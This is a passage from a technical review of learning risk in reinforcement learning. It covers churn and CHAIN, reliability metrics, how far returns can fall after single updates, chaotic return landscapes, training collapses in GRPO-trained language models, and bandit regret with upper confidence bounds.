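CHAIN reduced churn in every algorithm for which Tang and Berseth report measurements. Its effect on returns varied more, as a selection of their results shows (± is the standard error).

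| Algorithm and task | Churn penalized | Without CHAIN | With CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with networks four times wider, Ant | Policy | 3,014 ± 224 | 4,917 ± 109 |
| PPO with networks four times wider, Humanoid | Policy | 2,998 ± 238 | 4,831 ± 231 |
| AWAC, pen-human | Policy | 81.1 ± 13.5 | 99.7 ± 2.0 |
| IQL, antmaze-umaze-diverse | Value | 54.3 ± 5.5 | 71.7 ± 7.2 |
| IQL, antmaze-large-diverse | Policy | 30.3 ± 3.6 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

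The AWAC row is especially relevant to risk because the runs appear to have become much more alike as well as better. But Tang and Berseth took the AWAC baseline from a public benchmark, so the comparison of spreads is less reliable than it looks.

The IQL results fit the chain explanation poorly. Tang and Berseth point out that IQL trains its value networks without using the policy, which breaks the loop at step 4. CHAIN still improved most of IQL's scores, so reducing churn can evidently help even without a chain. The gains in other algorithms therefore don't by themselves show that the chain caused the harm. In TD3 and SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, penalizing both kinds of churn at once did not easily improve on penalizing one.

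Lowering the learning rate to reduce churn had mixed effects on performance. Halving TD3's learning rate cut its return on Walker2d from 4,059 to 2,775, but halving DoubleDQN's raised its score in both games tested, from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway. Tang and Berseth conclude that a lower learning rate can't solve the problem of churn. Their conclusion fits the TD3 results better than the DoubleDQN ones.

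### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later research connects churn to the loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new things. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied agents that face a sequence of tasks and found that churn gets worse as plasticity declines. They attribute this to a falling rank of the matrix that contains k for every pair of inputs. As the rank falls, the network can change in fewer independent directions, so it becomes harder to correct one output without moving others. They report that a version of CHAIN for continual learning outperformed the baselines on four families of benchmarks.

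*Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* is based on the same diagnosis but changes the network instead of the loss function, combining a fixed pathway with a learnable one. However, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that learning can fail even when a network's outputs hardly vary.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) bound how much a change in value estimates can change the policy. Their agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value and a higher temperature α makes the choice more random. They measure the difference between two policies by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that if two sets of estimates for a state differ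 by at most D, and both policies use a temperature of at least D/κ, then the KL divergence between the policies is at most 2κ.

The theorem is meant for separate training runs, but its proof needs only two sets of estimates, which could also come from before and after an update. In the left-and-right example, the greedy policy switched completely from left to right, while a policy with a temperature of 1 would lower the probability of going left only from 52.5% to 49.5%.

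Hussing and colleagues' algorithm raises the temperature where two value networks disagree and lowers it as they converge. Across 18 control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by around half, though learning was somewhat slower. They also show that a high temperature everywhere can impair policy optimization and worsen errors in the value estimates.

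### Churn as a form of exploration

Churn can help an agent learn by varying the experience it collects. Schaul and colleagues set DoubleDQN's ε to 0 after the first 2% of training, so that it always took its highest-rated action. It still learned well in many games, because the highest-rated action kept changing. When they kept ε at 0 and also made the agent act on its target network, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

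Churn can therefore be useful, but the agent needed far less of it than DoubleDQN produces. Acting on a copy of the network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, and Advantage Learning, which has lower churn, performed better than ordinary Q-learning when ε was 0. Without random actions, R2D2 was less robust than DoubleDQN, and its exploration seemed to suffer in half of the games. Schaul and colleagues suggest this was because R2D2 had no early phase of heavy random exploration and went through only about ten thousand policies in training, compared with ten million for DoubleDQN.

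Setting ε to 0 removes deliberate random actions, but a learning agent will still try new ones because the updates keep changing which action has the highest estimated value. Schaul and colleagues think these new actions are likely to have nearly the highest estimates. That could make them safer than random actions when some actions are deadly, but only if the estimates are roughly right.

### Why churn is not a measure of harm

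How much an update changes the average return depends on which actions it changes and where. Sandhu and Parr use an exact formula for this, due to Kakade and Langford (2002):

V^π'(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A^π(s, a)]

V^π(s₀) is the true expected return of the old policy π from the starting state. The advantage A^π(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow π than to follow π throughout. The average is over the states and actions that the new policy π' encounters. W̄ contains no advantages, and Schaul and colleagues average it over states from the agent's past experience.

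On the cliff-walking grid, the agent can make decisions in 37 cells. Suppose it follows the edge route, never explores, and receives an update that changes its preferred action in all 12 cells of the top row. Averaged over the 37 cells, W̄ is 32%, but the agent's return stays at −13 because it never visits the top row. If the update instead changes "right" to "down" in a single cell directly above the cliff, W̄ is less than 3%, but the agent walks off the cliff, restarts, and walks off again at the same place until another update changes the action or someone ends the episode.

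If W̄ counted only the 13 cells on the route, it would be 0 for the first update and 8% for the second, making the second look worse. It would still count a step off the cliff the same as a harmless detour.

In the Atari game Pong, performance stayed flat while 5% of greedy actions changed with each update. In Catch, once the agent had learned to play optimally, the changes became concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference. The Freeway results are the clearest evidence against using churn to gauge danger. One of three DoubleDQN runs learned to play well, while the other two, which had much lower churn, collapsed to a score of zero.

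## How far returns can fall during training

Churn doesn't measure harm, so researchers have also looked at returns. They can record any falls in return during a training run, or they can stop at one point in the run, try many alternative updates from there, and see how far the return could have fallen.

### Falls along a training curve

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed metrics for observed falls in returns. Four of them measure risk, and each is a CVaR that averages the worst values of a different quantity.

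| Metric | What it averages the worst values of |
|---|---|
| Short-term risk across time | Changes in performance from one evaluation to the next within a run |
| Long-term risk across time | Drawdowns within a run |
| Risk across runs | Final performances of separate training runs |
| Risk across rollouts | Returns of one trained policy that no longer changes |

Drawdown, a measure from finance, is the gap between the current performance R_t and the best performance so far:

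D_t = R_t − max(R₁, …, R_t)

Suppose two training runs produce these average returns at five evaluations.

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Drawdown in A | 0 | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Drawdown in B | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 |

The worst single change is −40 in A and −10 in B, but the worst drawdown is −40 in both. A loses 40 points at once and recovers them by the next evaluation, whereas B declines slowly and stays down. The CVaR of drawdown, here the average of the worst two of the five drawdowns, is −20 in A and −35 in B. A is therefore safer by this measure, although B is safer by worst single change.

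These numbers depend on when the evaluations happen. Without evaluations 2 and 4, run A's results would be 60, 60 and 100, with no fall. Chan and colleagues divide each change by the time between evaluations so that the short-term metric doesn't depend systematically on evaluation frequency. Drawdown still depends on that frequency, because more evaluations give more chances to record a high peak. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments that evaluate equally often.

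It also matters whether falls last. Chan and colleagues describe Atari training curves as accumulated shocks, in which a fall persists until later changes happen to reverse it. Their evidence is mixed, since a standard statistical test rejected a random-walk model in 72% of the runs.

None of the four metrics isolates learning risk. The training curves in these experiments average the returns of recent episodes, in which the agent was still exploring. A fall in such a curve can come from the environment, exploration or an update, and a policy that was terrible for only one update would barely change the average. Risk across rollouts doesn't measure the effect of updates, because the policy stays fixed during the rollouts.

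### Average performance and reliability

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task. SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every metric during training. After training, both were relatively unreliable.

They found a similar mismatch among four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, which estimates quantiles of the return, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability metrics. With only five runs per game, the CVaR across runs at any level up to 20% is the result of the worst run. The overall ranking has to rely on the number of games.

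Later work has adopted the metrics unevenly. *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses all of them. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the CVaRs of changes and drawdown when it ranks algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a simulation study of public policy, measures how much rewards fluctuate during training. In that study, rewards fluctuated less with plain TD3 and DDPG, a related older algorithm, than with versions designed to account for uncertainty.

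Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied some of the metrics to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 agents for each setting and tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes. They scored policies by the number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better. In the more realistic of their two simulators, they compared the standard reward, which combines many penalties, with a simple one that gives 1 whenever the network is sufficiently secure.

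| Reward used in training | Average score | Average score in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Standard | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The simple reward led to a better average but a worse tail. In the other simulator, simple rewards given for a secure network improved both the average and the tail.

Bates and colleagues also report that training fluctuated far less with simple rewards, by more than a factor of ten in that other simulator. Part of this gap may come from the scale of the rewards, since the dense rewards subtract 1 for every compromised machine, in networks of up to 50, while the simple rewards stay between −1 and 1. They did not use the CVaR of changes or of drawdown, so their tail results describe trained agents rather than falls during training.

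### How far a single update can lower the return

A training curve shows only one of the paths that training could have taken. Each update uses one minibatch out of many, and a different draw could have produced a much worse policy. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured this variation by estimating the post-update return distribution, which is the distribution of returns after updating the same policy with different minibatches.

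Researchers trained PPO, TD3 and SAC to control simulated walking and running robots. They ran each algorithm 20 times and saved 10 policies per run, for a total of 600. For each saved policy, they computed 1,000 separate updates, each starting from that policy, and ran every updated policy for up to 1,000 time steps. The simulator and the updated policies were deterministic, and every test began in the same state, so only the updates could make returns from the same saved policy differ.

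For TD3 and SAC, the updates differed only in which stored records the algorithm sampled. For PPO, a randomly perturbed version of the policy collected new data for each update. PPO's spread therefore includes the effect of exploration on the training data, but not the return lost directly by taking exploratory actions.

To count severe falls, Rahn and colleagues defined the left-tail probability. For positive returns Y, it is

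LTP(Y) = P[0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y)]

They estimated the mode, which is the most common return, from a histogram with 100 bins. In the earlier example where 95% of updates led to a mean return of 100 and 5% to a mean of 20, the mode is about 100, the threshold is 50 and the left-tail probability is 5%. They preferred the mode to the mean as a reference because failures pull the mean away from what the policy usually achieves.

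The left-tail probability ignores how far returns fall. If the bad updates led to returns of 45 instead of 20, it would still be 5%. A policy that always performs terribly can have a left-tail probability of zero, because its returns can't fall much further. The measure therefore needs to be read alongside the average return.

Policies with about the same average post-update return differed greatly in how often a single update did serious damage. Almost no update seriously harmed some policies, while up to roughly 10% of updates to others cut the return by at least half.

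SAC found two policies with similar returns for a one-legged hopping robot. One hopped in a curved posture that was sometimes faster, but it often failed after an update. The other stayed upright and could be slower, but it kept its return after nearly every update. Average return alone would give no reason to prefer the upright policy.

Jabs and colleagues measured the spread of post-update returns again for PPO on four of these robots. The standard deviation was 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2D. These figures can't be used to rank the tasks by risk, because they aren't adjusted for the different returns the robots earn.

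The value function's estimates after each of 10,000 updates had a correlation of 0.74 with the returns that followed on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on Ant and Hopper, and only 0.20 on Walker2D. An agent on Walker2D would therefore get little warning of a bad update from its value estimates.

### Sudden missteps

A return can halve because the robot moves at half its usual speed, or because it walks normally and then falls over. To find out which happens, Rahn and colleagues picked TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. They took two trials from each policy's updates, a successful one with a return within 10% of the average and a failing one with a return below half the mode, and compared their rewards step by step.

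In nearly every pair, the two robots earned reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. Walker2D then fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing and only sometimes recovered.

The loss from a misstep depends heavily on when it happens. If a walker earns 3 points per step, a full episode of 1,000 steps is worth 3,000 points. A fall that ends the episode at step 300 leaves it with 900 points, and a fall at step 900 leaves it with 2,700, which would be too high to count toward the left-tail probability.

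Because the trials were selected because they failed, they show how returns collapse but not how often. They also show that a short test could miss a failing policy, since its first few hundred steps can look perfect.

The collapses did not depend on the particular starting state either. When Rahn and colleagues started Ant and Walker2D from other states that TD3 had visited in training, the return distributions still had long lower tails.

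### Valleys between runs but not within them

Rahn and colleagues also looked at what lies between two policies with similar returns. They mixed the parameters of the two,

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

and moved α from 0 to 1. When the policies came from different training runs, the mixtures often passed through a wide valley in which the robot earned very little. When they came from the same run, there was typically no such valley, even with more than 100,000 updates between them.

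A broader test used 500 pairs of each kind for every robot and 100 mixtures per pair, with a little random noise added to the parameters. A mixture counted as a collapse if its return fell below 10% of the worse original policy's return. Pairs from the same run had far fewer collapses.

This is compatible with the finding that one update can halve the return. A valley is a wide region where nearly all policies are poor, whereas the failures after single updates are more like isolated poor policies among good ones. The policies along a straight line through such an area can have a good average return even if some of them are poor.

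Some lines between policies from the same run led from a pitted area to a smooth one. A policy with a heavy tail can therefore have a safer counterpart that performs equally well, with no poor policies in between, though ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the safer one. Rahn and colleagues used this observation to design a method that rejects bad updates.

They suggest that each run specializes in one family of behaviours. That would explain the pattern, but the valleys between runs don't prove it. Two networks can behave similarly even if their internal units are arranged differently, and averaging their parameters may then produce a network that behaves like neither.

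### Why tiny changes matter in a deterministic world

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explain how returns can jump when the policy and the environment are both deterministic. An update changes an action slightly, which puts the robot in a slightly different position at the next step. In a chaotic system, the distance between the old and new trajectories grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting shrinks the effect on the return by γ^t. If the initial distance is d, the discounted difference at step t is roughly

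γ^t · e^(λt) · d = e^((λ + ln γ)t) · d

The effect of a small policy update on the return depends on λ, the exponential rate at which the old and new policies' trajectories diverge, and on the discount factor γ. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting shrinks the difference faster than it grows, so a small update has a proportionately small effect. Above that threshold, the discounted difference keeps growing until the trajectories are as far apart as the environment allows. For γ = 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.01, so this happens when the distance between trajectories grows by slightly more than 1% per step.

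Wang and colleagues prove that above this threshold the change in return is at most a constant times the size of the parameter change raised to the power

p = −ln γ / λ

They also give an example in which no better bound is possible. Since p is below 1, a plot of return against the parameters can be fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in and has no slope for a gradient method to follow.

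Suppose λ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the agent earns the same reward at every step. If an update shifts the robot's position by a millionth of the maximum distance, the trajectories are the maximum distance apart after about 138 steps, when a quarter of the discounted reward is still to come. With a shift a thousand times smaller, this takes about 207 steps and an eighth of the reward is still to come, so the smaller shift only halves the reward at stake.

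A simple system from the same paper behaves this way. The state s starts at 0.9, the policy picks the action θs, and the next state is (1 − s) times the action. Two nearly equal values of θ give these states.

| Step | θ = 3.900 | θ = 3.901 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| 14 | 0.236 | 0.441 |

Whether a real task behaves like this depends on the task and on γ. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the return of an inverted pendulum varied smoothly with the policy parameters. For acrobot, a double pendulum known for its chaotic motion, the plot of the return grew more jagged as γ rose and looked completely irregular at 0.99. For Hopper, the plot was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 and irregular at 0.99. But these policies had randomly chosen parameters, so the results don't show how the return varies for trained agents.

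Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied trained agents in deterministic tasks. Agents trained with SAC and TD3 were stable on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but chaotic on all the walking and running tasks. None of the tasks was chaotic without a controller, so the trained policies evidently helped create the chaos. In one test, changing a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps and significantly different total rewards.

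Young and Pugeault changed the robot's state, not its policy, but a policy update can start the same growth by changing an action. They also found that chaotic motion can still earn high rewards. On the pole-balancing task, Dreamer V3, a learning algorithm that plans with a learned model of the environment, produced mildly chaotic motion but stayed in a high-reward region. A large fall in returns requires both sensitivity to small changes and a low-reward state the robot can end up in, such as a posture from which it can't recover.

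The fractal theory doesn't strictly cover the robots that Rahn and colleagues tested, because it concerns episodes that never end. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth when the episode is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. But a smooth function can still be extremely steep. With λ = 0.1, a small distance can grow about 22,000-fold in 100 steps. An episode that stops when the robot falls also has a real threshold, where a tiny change in posture decides whether the episode runs for hundreds more steps.

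The shifting targets of reinforcement learning don't appear to be the main cause of this sensitivity. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies, using fixed data and no value function. On average, the copies had similar returns and left-tail probabilities to the originals. On Walker2D, though, a copy's left-tail probability correlated only weakly with the original's (0.22, against 0.98 on HalfCheetah), so imitating a safe policy didn't reliably produce another safe one.

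### Cost of measurement and evidence from other tasks

Testing 1,000 updates for 1,000 steps each takes up to a million steps per policy, as many as Rahn and colleagues used to train each TD3 or SAC agent. This was practical because their simulator runs many copies of a task in parallel. A physical robot would fall each time a failing update was tested.

Even a test of 1,000 updates is too small to detect rare collapses reliably. If one update in 10,000 caused a collapse, the test would miss it about 90% of the time, but a training run of a million updates would have about 100 collapses. The harm would depend on how quickly later updates repaired the policy, which a test of single updates can't measure.

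Most of the measurements come from simulated locomotion, where a policy can lose nearly all of its return if the robot falls over. Rahn and colleagues ran a smaller test with PPO on four Atari games. In most cases, the returns after a single update varied a lot relative to their average, so sensitivity to updates isn't limited to locomotion. But the distributions had different shapes, and the left-tail probability described them less well. The figure of up to roughly 10% therefore shouldn't be applied to games, let alone to unrelated tasks.

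In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence to small control problems and navigation in empty grid rooms, with tasks that change during training. They made increasingly large random changes to a network's parameters and recorded the size at which half of the altered policies no longer solved the task. Policies trained with PPO failed at smaller changes than policies found by evolution strategies, a method that tests many randomly altered copies of a network and moves it towards the better ones.

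PPO's policies were just as fragile along the path of PPO's own updates as in random directions, so their fragility isn't limited to changes that PPO would never make. But the experiment measured how large a change a policy can withstand, not how often an ordinary update breaks it, so it gives no figure to compare with the 10%.

Methods that tolerate change can also perform worse. On HalfCheetah, PPO and its variants reached higher returns than evolution strategies, even when the task stayed the same. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to narrow peaks in the return, which gradient updates can climb and evolution strategies smooth over.

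## Sudden collapse when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and in some runs the model goes from solving more than half of all test problems to solving almost none within 20 updates. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The environment is therefore deterministic unless the model calls outside tools.

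In training on checkable answers, the model works through a problem and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

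If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely.

GRPO has no value function, so it has no bootstrapping, moving targets or chain effect between critic and actor. But the Atari experiments on churn showed that a network can keep switching actions even when its targets are fixed. GRPO still computes each update from a random sample of problems and answers, and an update on one problem also changes the answers to others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The updated model then generates the next batch of training text. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in the reward can affect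 later learning in this way.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a group consists of two wrong answers with rewards of 0 and −0.001, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right.

### What a collapse looks like

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) report the fall within 20 updates in *Two is better than one*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, without giving it correct answers. The reward depended both on how many of seven sampled answers agreed and on how confident the model was in its own tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, then fell to 56.6% at step 240 and 1.1% at step 260. They tested the model every 20 steps, so the fall could have come from one bad update or built up over several.

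Each signal also failed when used alone. With agreement as the only reward, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 0 between steps 120 and 140, while the outputs grew longer. With confidence as the only reward, the outputs shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100. GRPO with true answers still had 97.7% of its peak accuracy at step 340, so the self-generated reward probably contributed to the collapses.

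A collapsed model may still have most of its ability. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-step questions that require calls to software tools. The study sorted outputs into four groups: valid tool calls, valid replies, text with misplaced control tokens, and collapsed outputs. A collapsed output consists almost entirely of control tokens, such as a marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

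GRPO lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 3.5 to 0 and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5 to 1.5. The 1.5B model's score started so close to zero that its fall is weak evidence of collapse by itself. Hao and colleagues also tested this model on a second benchmark, which is more informative because they ran it in two output formats.

| Output format on the second benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
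|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Different from training | 26.00 | 24.75 |

On simple tasks, the model could evidently still choose tools, but it could no longer write the calls in the format it had practised. This conclusion does not extend to multi-turn tasks, where its score in the different format was 0 both before and after training.

Hao and colleagues prevented the collapse by alternating GRPO with supervised training on correct solutions to questions the model had failed. This raised the 1.5B model's score on the original benchmark to 20.0, and adding written reflections on its attempts raised it to 25.75. These two versions scored only 8.75 and 12.00 in the unfamiliar format. Supervised training only before GRPO helped the 1.5B model but left Qwen3-1.7B with a score of 0.

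### Length penalties

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often write thousands of tokens for easy problems, so developers add a reward for brevity. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per problem. It counts a run as collapsed when reasoning falls below a fixed length (500 tokens for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

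One reward gave a brevity bonus to correct answers only. Other rewards also applied a length term with weight β to wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500.

| Step | Correct only, run 1 | Correct only, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| 600 | 88.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| 800 | 87.0% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
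| 1,000 | 87.8% | 55.8% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 59.6% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

All eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed. The correct-only reward collapsed in one of two runs, which differed only in the random seed. Even the run that didn't collapse seems to have become worse at harder problems, since its score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%.

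Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on GRPO's normalization, arguing that advantages grow without limit when all answers in a group are wrong and have nearly the same length. But dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages bounded. They are always +1 and −1 in a group of two, and can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, in a group of 16. A better explanation is that normalization cancels the weight β in such groups, so a β of 0.01 produces the same advantages as 0.10. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, 2.8% of groups of 16 contain only wrong answers.

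The published formula raises another difficulty. For a wrong answer of ℓ tokens, with a maximum length of L, the length term in the β experiments is

−β(1 − ℓ/L)

This gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, but the explanation only works if training pushes wrong answers to be shorter. Either the formula contains a sign error or the explanation doesn't fit these runs. A simpler penalty of 0.3ℓ/L on every answer does favour short answers, and training with it also collapsed, with accuracy at 68.0% after 1,200 steps.

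Their remedy, ACOER, rewards short answers only when they are correct, and it measures length against a budget that follows the model's recent answer lengths. It also reduces the bonus for short answers when accuracy drops by more than two percentage points. The model trained with ACOER finished at 88.4% on MATH-500 and used 62% fewer tokens than the untrained model.

### Text the current model would hardly write

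GRPO systems usually reuse a batch of sampled answers for a few updates, often four, before sampling again. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) raised the number of updates to 1,024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the usual clipping, which limits each token's influence on an update, the model learned less than it did with fresh answers. With looser clipping, it improved quickly and then collapsed.

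For each token, the algorithm compares its probability under the current policy with its probability under the older policy that wrote it:

ρₜ = π_new(token | earlier text) / π_old(token | earlier text)

GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, ρₜ. This weight doesn't reflect whether the current model would still write the text leading up to that token, which depends on the product of all the earlier ratios. Suppose one token in a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.0001 and all the others have a ratio of 1. The current model is 10,000 times less likely than the old one to write the answer up to and including that token, but every later token counts fully towards the update.

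Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving parts of below-average answers out of the update. Training still collapsed when they left out only the tokens with ratios below 0.0001, but not when they left out the other tokens after the first of these. So the later tokens caused the collapse, although their own ratios looked harmless.

Their method drops the whole answer once such a token appears. It averaged 48.0% on five maths tests, against 47.3% for ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch. Since they provoked the collapse with very old samples and loose clipping, the experiment doesn't show how often this mechanism causes collapse in ordinary training.

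### Coupling between problems

An update on one problem can also push the answers to many others in the same direction. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models N two-answer problems trained on a majority-vote reward. Each problem has its own parameter uᵢ, and all of them share a parameter v. The preference for one answer over the other is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where λ is the strength of the coupling. On average, training changes this preference at the rate

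dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · mean(F)

Here F is the push towards the answer the model is already most likely to give. The first term shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often, but the second does not, because every problem updates the shared parameter. With more problems, individual answers take longer to settle, so a small common bias has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, about 536 in one simulated setting, the model tends to end up giving the same answer to all of them, which makes the self-made reward perfect but leaves accuracy at chance.

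Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the halves swapped, which cancels the effect of any parameter change that shifts all answers equally. No run of this version collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable shared bias, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run collapsed.

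This is strong evidence that coupling can cause collapse when the majority vote sets the reward. It applies less clearly when the reward comes from checking answers, because a wrong answer that spread to every problem would then stop earning reward. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced prevented uniform answers in the Transformer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another pattern unrelated to the task.

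### Loss of diversity

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that late collapses also occur with checkable answers, in Qwen and Phi models. They define a strategy as a group of answers whose probabilities rise and fall together under updates, and measure this with dot products of gradients, much like k in the churn formula. They theorize that GRPO concentrates on one strategy per problem, while good accuracy across varied problems needs several.

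As a warning signal, they compute

‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the network's raw outputs. The index is about 1 when the answers' gradients are unrelated and equals the group size when they are identical. It crossed a threshold of 1.013 before accuracy fell. This is only a correlation, and many other things also change late in training.

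Huang and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's strategies by prompting it with four solution methods per problem and penalizing any method that gained probability faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B then scored 56.7% on AIME26, a 30-problem maths contest, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline, a difference of four problems. Adding only the prompts left GRPO at 43.3%, so the penalty probably produced the gain. This supports preserving strategies as a remedy, but it doesn't prove that losing them caused the baseline collapses.

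Joarder and colleagues tried to preserve token diversity by penalizing probability changes in the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of randomness. With this penalty, the model kept 88.9% of its peak accuracy at step 340, and training stayed stable through step 280 at three penalty strengths spanning a 200-fold range. In their run that rewarded only agreement, the final answers converged, but the outputs were becoming more random as training collapsed, so low token diversity can't explain every collapse.

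| Proposed cause | Result of changing it | Evidence that is only correlational |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on text the current model would hardly write | Leaving out the later text prevented collapse | Ratios in below-average answers fell before collapse |
| Coupling between problems | Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back | Coupling measured before training helped to rank runs by risk |
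| Loss of diversity | Penalties that preserve variety improved accuracy or stability | The warning index rose before accuracy fell |
| Control tokens taking over | Alternating with supervised training helped, but it changed much more than these tokens | Malformed control tokens became more frequent |

### Design fault or risk

A method that collapses under every seed has a design fault, and rerunning it won't help. When only some seeds collapse, the outcome depends on chance, which is learning risk in the strict sense. The length penalties on wrong answers look like a design fault, because every method that used them failed. The correct-only reward looks like learning risk.

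Ding's simulations show this risk most clearly. With 584 problems, close to the critical number, some runs collapsed and others did not, although they differed only in sampling noise. About the first 100 passes through the problems decided the outcome. In one Transformer setting, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. The 42 runs used six seeds at each of seven training-set sizes.

The language-model experiments have too few runs to estimate the probability of collapse. Joarder and colleagues ran each training curve once, so their data do not show whether the fall from 56.6% to 1.1% would recur with another seed. Lee and colleagues show two seeds only for the correct-only reward. If one of two runs collapses, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of collapse is about 1% to 99%. Even six collapses in six runs would only show that the probability is above about 54%.

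It is similarly uncertain whether the fixes work. ACOER's run did not collapse, but neither did one of the two runs with the plain correct-only reward. Showing with 95% confidence that a fix keeps the probability of collapse below 5% would require 59 runs without a collapse. Lee and colleagues report 48 GPU-hours per run, so 59 runs would take more than 2,800 GPU-hours for a model of only 1.7 billion parameters.

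## Rare, very costly learning histories in a fixed environment

Measuring how often a rare collapse occurs is too expensive with language models. The multi-armed bandit, the simplest learning problem, is small enough for mathematicians to derive the probability of a disastrous run. They have shown that the algorithms with the lowest average losses have occasional runs in which they choose the wrong action almost every time.

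### Bandits, regret and upper confidence bounds

A bandit has K possible actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each play of arm i gives a random reward from a fixed distribution, whose mean the agent doesn't know. There is only one state, and no play affects the rewards available later. The regret after T plays is

R(T) = Σ Δᵢ Nᵢ(T)

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and that of arm i, and Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the agent has played arm i. Because the formula uses mean rewards, an agent that always plays the best arm has zero regret, however unlucky its rewards are. Regret in this sense leaves out environment risk and counts only the agent's choices.

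The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to choose. For rewards that follow a bell curve with a known variance σ², it plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2σ² log t / n)

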